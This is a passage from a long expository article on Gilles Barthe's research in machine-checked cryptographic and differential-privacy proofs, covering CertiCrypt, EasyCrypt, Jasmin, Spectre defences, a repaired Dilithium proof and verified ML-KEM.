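| Early examples | ElGamal, Hashed ElGamal, OAEP, full-domain hash signatures, zero-knowledge protocols | Hashed ElGamal, Cramer–Shoup encryption |
| Final check | Coq | compiles the result into a CertiCrypt proof |

CertiCrypt's routine changes to a program include replacing a procedure call with the procedure's code, deleting lines that have no effect, and moving a random choice earlier or later. Each comes with a Coq proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. The rest of a proof was laborious to write. In *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes* (2009), Zanella-Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues checked two security proofs for full-domain hash, a signature scheme in which the signer hashes a message and applies the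 inverse of a function such as RSA to the result. Each proof took about 3,000 lines, and Zanella-Béguelin estimates that about a third of the scripts dealt with facts about probability.

They checked two proofs because the results differ in strength. Bellare and Rogaway's original proof gives a looser limit on an attacker's chance of forging a signature than a later one by Jean-Sébastien Coron, so it requires a longer key for the same guarantee. Bruno Blanchet and David Pointcheval had already proved the scheme secure in 2006 with CryptoVerif, a more automatic tool than CertiCrypt, but only with the looser limit. Using CertiCrypt took more work but gave the tighter limit.

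In his 2010 thesis, Zanella Béguelin named automation as the main priority and suggested handing much of the pRHL reasoning to SMT solvers, programs that decide logical formulas about numbers and other data. EasyCrypt did this. In 2011 Barthe and colleagues called their own tool "significantly easier to use" than its predecessors and argued that working cryptographers might plausibly adopt it. Several of them conceded in *Fully Automated Analysis of Padding-Based Encryption in the Computational Model* (2012) that EasyCrypt still could not find proofs automatically for many interesting schemes.

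The early case studies covered schemes that cryptographers had already analysed on paper. In *Verified Security of Redundancy-Free Encryption from Rabin and RSA*, Barthe, Pointcheval and Zanella-Béguelin (2012) used EasyCrypt on a new scheme, so the design had a machine-checked proof from the start. An early overview of the tool, *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs*, by Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, also mentions hash function designs and ways of using block ciphers.

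The 2011 paper won the Best Paper Award at CRYPTO (IMDEA Software Institute, 2011). Barthe gave one of the two plenary keynotes at ETAPS 2013, a group of European software conferences, on computer-aided cryptographic proofs (IMDEA Software Institute, 2013). He also gave a keynote in Paris at EUROCRYPT 2017, which the IMDEA Software Institute (2017) ranks as the second most prestigious venue in cryptography. So he had an audience among both cryptographers and people who study programs. In 2010 and 2011 he chaired or co-chaired the programme committees of four conferences, according to his SIGPLAN biography.

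### Differential privacy

The same logic turned out to be useful for statistics about people. A hospital might want to publish how many of its patients have a disease without revealing whether any particular patient does. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed, is a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the output. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ only in one person's data. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

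> Pr[A(D₁) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) in S] + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

The standard method is to add random noise. Suppose 41 patients in D₁ have the disease and 42 in D₂. The algorithm adds a random whole number n to the count, choosing n with probability proportional to e^(−ε|n|), so that large values are rare. Pairing noise n on D₁ with noise n−1 on D₂ makes both runs publish the same number. The probabilities of these two noise values differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

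Probability theorists call such a pairing a coupling, and had long used couplings to compare random processes. Hsu's thesis starts from the observation that a pRHL proof constructs a coupling. The one-time pad proof constructs an exact coupling, because paired keys are equally likely. Privacy proofs require approximate couplings, in which the probabilities of paired values can differ by an amount measured by ε. Barthe, Boris Köpf, Federico Olmedo and Zanella Béguelin had already adapted pRHL to approximate couplings and called the result apRHL.

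For years, proofs in apRHL relied on the fact that running an ε-private algorithm and an ε′-private algorithm is (ε+ε′)-private. For some well-known algorithms, this gives a much weaker guarantee than they actually provide. Above Threshold takes a list of numerical questions about a dataset, where one person's data can change each answer by at most 1, and returns the position of the first answer that is roughly above a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold and to every answer. Adding up ε for a thousand questions gives 1,000ε, but the algorithm is ε-private however many questions there are.

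Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) verified this in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, although they admit they had long thought such examples were out of reach for their methods. The noise is set so that moving the threshold by 1 costs ε/2 and moving an answer by 1 costs ε/4. Suppose the run on D₁ returns position i. To show that the paired run on D₂ also returns i, choose the pairing as follows:

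- Make the noisy threshold in the second run exactly 1 higher. This costs ε/2.
- For every question before i, use the same noise in both runs, which costs nothing. The noisy answers then differ by at most 1. Since they were below the threshold in the first run, they are also below the higher threshold in the second.
- For question i, make the noisy answer in the second run exactly 1 higher. The true answers may already differ by 1 in the wrong direction, so the noise may have to move by 2, which costs at most ε/2. The answer was at or above the threshold in the first run, and both have risen by 1, so it still is in the second.

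The total is ε. If no answer passes the threshold, the same argument works without the last step. Each position i needs its own pairing. This avoids the trap with the two coins because each pairing first becomes an inequality about the probability of returning i, and inequalities can be added.

The Sparse Vector technique runs Above Threshold repeatedly to find several such questions. Handwritten proofs for Sparse Vector were notoriously hard to get right, as Hsu notes, and some published variants are not provably private at all. Barthe and colleagues also verified the exponential mechanism, which handles outputs that aren't numbers by picking an item from a list, favouring those with high scores. They checked both proofs in an experimental version of EasyCrypt. Hsu's thesis extended the method to more algorithms, but with proofs on paper.

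Choosing the pairings still took ingenuity. *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy* (2017) built on this work with a method that searches for pairings automatically, using couplings whose privacy loss can vary from one pair of outputs to another.

### What the proofs leave open

In *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs*, Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin (2012) give the typical form of a security theorem: for any attacker A who is likely to break the scheme, there is an attacker B who is likely to break the underlying assumption. The theorem is therefore conditional on that assumption, and nobody has proved the one used for ElGamal, decision Diffie–Hellman. If somebody finds a fast way to distinguish gˣʸ from gᶻ, the ElGamal theorem will remain true but will no longer show that the scheme is secure. Differential privacy needs no such assumption, because its bound holds however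 much computing power the attacker has.

A proof also covers only the attacks that its game allows. The ElGamal game never lets the attacker ask for a decryption. In practice, an attacker could multiply the second part of the ciphertext (gʸ, gˣʸ·m) by a known h and persuade the receiver to decrypt the result. The decryption is h·m, from which the attacker can recover m. The machine-checked proof is still correct, because its game excludes this attack. The OAEP proofs treat hash functions as if they returned truly random values, which no real hash function does.

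As with the bytecode verifier, trusting a CertiCrypt proof means trusting Coq, the model of how programs run and the statement of the theorem, but not the intermediate games. With EasyCrypt, anyone who accepts the solvers' answers without the final check in Coq has to trust the solvers too. A cryptographer also has to decide whether the theorem's numbers are good enough. CertiCrypt could automatically check that B stays efficient as keys grow, but it offered no automated help with bounding B's actual running time.

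Zanella Béguelin concluded that machine-checked proofs of cryptographic schemes were feasible but took a high level of expertise and a lot of time, and that CertiCrypt was only a first step towards the tool for cryptographers that Halevi had called for.

The largest gap is between the algorithm and the software that people run. The games describe encryption in a small mathematical language, with perfect random numbers and an attacker who cannot time the computation. A programmer who implements a verified scheme can still make a mistake, use predictable randomness, or write code whose timing depends on the secret key. The privacy proofs have a similar gap. They assume whole-number noise with exact probabilities, so they don't cover a program that approximates the noise with rounded decimals. To close the gap for cryptography, Barthe and his collaborators had to prove properties of the code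 itself, which they did with a programming language named Jasmin.

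## The Max Planck institute in Bochum and proofs about running code, from 2019

The Senate of the Max Planck Society, a German organisation that runs its own research institutes, voted for a new security institute in November 2018. The federal and state governments agreed to fund it in May 2019, as the Society announced in *Two elite researchers for IT security and data protection* (2019). The founding directors were Barthe and Christof Paar, a professor at Ruhr University Bochum who had found security holes in contactless cards and keyless locks. The plan was for six departments and twelve research groups.

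A scientific director at a Max Planck institute heads a department and decides what it works on. By 2026 the institute had six directors, whom the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy lists with their departments:

| Department | Director |
|---|---|
| Principles of Security and Privacy | Gilles Barthe |
| Embedded Security | Christof Paar |
| Cryptographic Engineering | Peter Schwabe |
| System Security | Thorsten Holz |
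| Security and Privacy Engineering | Carmela Troncoso |
| Data Science for Humanity | Meeyoung Cha |

The institute started out in rooms at the university. Its own building, for 350 employees, is under construction on a former Opel factory site and should be ready in 2027, according to *Groundbreaking on Mark 51'7* by CASA, a Bochum research cluster on security. Barthe also belonged to CASA from 2019 to 2025.

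On his homepage, Barthe describes his latest research as verifying programs that make random choices, with applications to cryptography, differential privacy and machine learning. One of his machine learning publications, listed in dblp's *BibTeX records*, is a 2023 survey of algorithmic recourse with Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera. Recourse means telling people what they could change to get a different answer from an automated system, such as one that refused them a loan. Most of the work described below is about cryptographic code.

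### How a correct program leaks

Suppose a server accepts a message only if its 16-byte tag matches the one the server computes from the message and a secret key. The obvious way to compare the two tags is byte by byte, stopping at the first difference.

An attacker who wants to forge a message can send it 256 times, with a different first byte in the tag each time. The server rejects 255 of these after one comparison. For the remaining one, it also compares the second byte, so the rejection takes slightly longer. The attacker keeps that first byte and moves on to the second. The whole tag takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ for blind guessing. The attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays, but the attack is still feasible.

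The comparison gives the right answer on every input, so a proof of correctness would not catch the problem. A safer version looks at every byte:

> d := 0;
> for i from 0 to 15: d := d OR (a[i] ⊕ b[i]);
> accept if d = 0

Any difference between the tags a and b puts a 1 somewhere in d, and OR never removes it. The loop runs 16 times no matter where the tags differ. The last line depends on the secret tag, but it reveals only whether the server accepted the message, which the attacker finds out anyway.

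Memory accesses can also leak secrets. If a program looks up entry k of a table, where k is secret, the processor keeps that part of the table in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker running another program on the same machine can often time that program's memory accesses to work out which part of the cache changed, and so learn some bits of k.

Both problems are side channels, leaks through how a program runs. The usual defence is to make the program constant-time, which means that any two runs with the same public inputs take the same branches and access the same memory addresses, whatever the secrets are. This is noninterference again, with an observer who sees those branches and addresses. Despite the name, a constant-time program can take longer on a longer message if the length is public. The definition also does not cover instructions whose speed depends on their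 inputs, such as division on some processors.

### Jasmin

A compiler can make careful source code unsafe when translating it. For example, it could notice that d never returns to 0 once it has changed, and put the early exit back to save time. Cryptographers who want speed and control therefore often write assembly, the processor's own instructions in readable form, but assembly is hard to verify. In his slides *The Jasmin Workbench for High-Assurance & High-Speed Cryptography*, Grégoire (2023) argued that all guarantees, including correctness and protection against side channels, should hold at the assembly level.

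Jasmin is a programming language designed for this. It dates from Barthe's Madrid years. *Robust Constant-Time Cryptography* (2023) cites the first paper on it, published in 2017 by José Bacelar Almeida, Manuel Barbosa, Barthe, Grégoire, Vincent Laporte, Tiago Oliveira, Strub and three others. A Jasmin programmer can choose individual processor instructions, including ones that work on several numbers at once, but can also use named variables, loops and functions. These conveniences add no work when the program runs. For example, the compiled program always changes an array in place instead of copying it.

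A tool translates Jasmin programs into EasyCrypt, where the user can prove that the fast program computes the same thing as a short, readable specification. The user can then connect that result to a security proof about the specification.

The translation can also help prove that a program is constant-time. In *The Last Mile* (2019), the translated program keeps a list of every branch condition and memory address it uses. The program is constant-time if two runs with equal public inputs always produce equal lists, the kind of claim EasyCrypt was built to prove. An automatic proof step works out which inputs must be equal for the lists to match, and the user only has to check that they are all public. For the tag comparison that stops early, the list would show how many bytes matched, so those inputs would have to include the contents of the secret tag.

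Jasmin later got a type system for the same purpose. Like the older type systems for noninterference, it labels variables secret or public, but it forbids any branch on a secret and any memory address that depends on one. A separate proof shows that the compiler preserves the constant-time property.

### Spectre

In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that can extract secrets even from constant-time programs. Modern processors predict whether a branch condition is true and keep executing instructions before the condition is resolved. If the prediction was wrong, they undo the results of those instructions but not their effects on the cache.

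Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Barthe and colleagues (2023), in *Typing High-Speed Cryptography against Spectre v1*, give this example:

> if i < 10 then x := p[i];
> w[x] := 0

Here p is a public array with ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and a secret array s comes straight after it in memory. If i is 10, a correct run skips the first assignment. But if the processor predicts that i is below 10, it reads p[10], which is the first entry of s, and uses that secret as an address in w. By the time the processor detects the mistake, the cache has changed in a way that depends on the secret. An attacker can make this wrong prediction more likely by running the code many times beforehand with small values of i.

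One remedy is a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it has checked its guesses, but putting one after every branch is slow. A faster remedy keeps a flag that records whether the processor has guessed wrong. After a branch, the program rechecks the condition with an instruction whose result the processor does not guess, and updates the flag. Another instruction, protect, then replaces x with −1 only if the processor guessed wrong. The processor may still access w[−1], but that address does not depend on s.

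Protecting every value that a program reads from memory would also be wasteful. The type system in the 2023 paper identifies where protection is needed by adding a label, transient, between public and secret. A transient variable is public in every correct run but may hold a secret after a wrong guess. The type system doesn't allow a transient variable to be used as an address or a branch condition until the programmer adds a fence or a protect. A one-time pad needs no protects when it reads the message and the key, because both are already secret and the program never uses them as addresses.

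The theorem is that every program the type system accepts is speculative constant-time, meaning that two runs with equal public inputs take the same branches and access the same memory addresses, even if an attacker controls every prediction the processor makes. Real attackers have less control, so the type system may require protection against attacks that nobody could carry out.

In tests, protecting a highly optimised version of Kyber, a new encryption standard discussed below, slowed it by less than 1%. Protecting X25519, a common way for two computers to agree on a key, had essentially no effect on its speed. The programmers had more work, though, because fast code tends to use every register, the processor's fastest storage, and the flag needs one too. The team had to rearrange code and move some public values into registers left over from an older set of instructions.

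Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also pointed out that a protected library usually shares its memory with the application that calls it. If the application is vulnerable to Spectre, an attacker can steal the library's keys through the application instead. One solution is to run the cryptography as a separate process.

The 2023 paper dealt only with wrong guesses about branches. *Protecting cryptographic code against Spectre-RSB (and, in fact, all known Spectre variants)*, by Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, addressed the other known kinds of Spectre attack. Jasmin avoids one kind because it has no jumps to computed addresses, and a processor setting switches off another. The hard case was the end of a function, where an attacker can trick the processor into continuing almost anywhere in the program. The compiler now replaces each return with a series of tests that can lead only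 to places that call the function. The processor can still guess wrong, but the program can handle that with the flag.

Full protection slowed most of the cryptographic code they tested by less than 2%, and Kyber by about 5–7%. The Coq proof covers a small core language in which functions have no arguments, local variables or return values. The full Jasmin implementation must handle details that this language leaves out, so the proof supports the method more directly than the tool.

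### A gap in the Dilithium proof

A large quantum computer could break RSA and X25519. In 2016 NIST, the American standards agency, started a competition for replacements and later selected four of 69 candidates. They include Kyber, for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, for signatures, which NIST standardized as ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Dilithium signs a message m roughly like this:

1. The signer makes some random choices and computes a value w from them.
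2. The signer hashes w together with m to get a challenge c.
3. The signer uses the secret key to compute a response z to the challenge.
4. Some responses would reveal something about the key. If z is one of them, the signer throws everything away and starts again. Otherwise w and z form the signature.

A security proof has to allow for an attacker who collects signatures on messages of its choice before trying to forge a new one. The proof usually shows that these signatures don't help, because a simulator could produce equally convincing ones without the secret key. It treats the hash function as a table of random values, H, so the simulator can choose c first and then write it into the table as H(w, m).

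Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium*, found a gap in this step. An influential 2018 proof by Eike Kiltz, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Christian Schaffner changed the table only when the signer kept the response, which biases the table. Suppose half of all challenges lead to a response that the signer can keep, and call those challenges good. With real signatures, the table entry for the first w that the signer tries is good half the time. In the modified game, there are two cases:

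- Half the time the chosen c is good, and the game writes it into the table.
- The other half, c is bad and the game leaves the old entry alone. That entry is random, so it is good half the time.

The entry is therefore good three-quarters of the time. An attacker never sees the discarded values of w, so the difference is much harder to notice than it appears from these numbers. But the proof still needed to bound the effect of that difference, and it did not do so.

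The team discovered this while trying to write a version of the 2018 proof in EasyCrypt. Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner confirmed the gap, and there seemed to be no simple patch. The new proof first writes the challenge from every attempt into the table, which introduces no bias. It then removes the entries for discarded attempts. An attacker could notice the removal only by looking up a discarded w, which it would have to guess.

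The repaired proof gives a weaker bound than the 2018 paper claimed, but Dilithium's designers had left enough slack for the signature scheme to reach its intended security levels. Lee (2023) announced this on a public mailing list in a message signed by all ten co-authors, including Barthe. They said that Dilithium's parameters did not need to change, and encouraged others to check their own work if they had used the same technique.

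In the paper, Barthe and his co-authors argued that formally verifying any of the affected work would have exposed the gap earlier. That seems plausible, since their own attempt at verification exposed it. But another group independently found the same gap at about the same time, so formal verification was not the only way to find it.

The EasyCrypt proof is about 6,000 lines long. Signing has no maximum number of attempts, and parts of the argument change one attempt at a time, so the proof has infinitely many steps. The team had to show that the total loss across these steps has a finite bound. Christian Doczkal worked on the proof at MPI-SP, and Serge Fehr, Jelle Don and Yu-Hsuan Huang worked on it at CWI, Barthe's old institute in Amsterdam.

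The machine-checked proof covers only attackers without quantum computers, a serious limitation for a scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. The team also repaired the proof for quantum attackers, but on paper, because EasyCrypt could not yet handle it. The two proofs have the same overall structure, so checking the first by machine gives some confidence in the second.

### Kyber, from the algorithm to assembly

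With Kyber, one computer uses another's public key to create a random secret and a ciphertext that carries it. The other computer recovers the secret from the ciphertext, and the two can then use it to encrypt their messages.

Barthe and his collaborators verified Kyber in stages. *Formally verifying Kyber Episode IV* (Almeida, Pacheco, Barthe and nine others, 2023) presented the first formally verified implementations of Kyber and, as far as its authors knew, of any post-quantum scheme. They wrote a specification in EasyCrypt that closely follows the official description, and proved that Jasmin programs compute what it specifies. *Formally Verifying Kyber* (Almeida, Arranz Olmos and colleagues, 2024), presented at the CRYPTO conference, added a machine-checked security proof for ML-KEM, the standardised version of Kyber.

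In that proof's game, the attacker receives a ciphertext and a secret, and has to tell whether the secret is the one the ciphertext carries or an unrelated random one. Unlike in the ElGamal game, the attacker can have any other ciphertext decrypted, so the proof covers the kind of attack that breaks ElGamal.

These proofs were about Jasmin source code. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) extended the guarantee to the assembly that the compiler produces. Barthe wrote it with Santiago Arranz-Olmos and Lionel Blatter at MPI-SP, and with Grégoire, Laporte and Paolo Torrini at INRIA. The program they worked on is a highly optimised version of ML-KEM that the messaging app Signal uses.

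The Jasmin compiler already had a correctness proof, but it covered only programs that always end and make no random choices. ML-KEM needs random-looking numbers from 0 to 3,328. To get one, it takes 12 bits, which give a number from 0 to 4,095, and tries again if the number is too large. About 81% of attempts succeed. The chance of ten failures in a row is about one in 19 million, but no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough.

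To deal with this, the team described each program as a tree that branches at every random choice and may be infinite. They added up the probabilities of all the results the program reaches within n steps, then let n grow. For the loop above, the probability of having a number after n attempts is about 1 − 0.19ⁿ, which approaches 1. A run that never ends adds nothing to the total.

They then proved in Rocq that the compiler turns a Jasmin program into assembly with an equivalent tree, and that equivalent trees give every result the same probability. An attack on the assembly would therefore also be an attack on the source code, and the earlier proof rules out such attacks under its assumptions. The theorem applies to any security property expressible as a game of this kind, so it should also be useful for other Jasmin programs.

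A user still has to trust Rocq's core, the OCaml compiler, the formal model of the processor's instructions, and the parts of the Jasmin compiler that read the source and print the assembly. The security proof for the source also depends on EasyCrypt.

This theorem assumes an attacker who can use ML-KEM only through its official interface and cannot time it or observe the cache. It therefore does not cover Spectre attacks, and the protections against them have separate proofs. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues plan to connect those proofs to the theorem, starting with a type system that checks the assembly itself for leaks.
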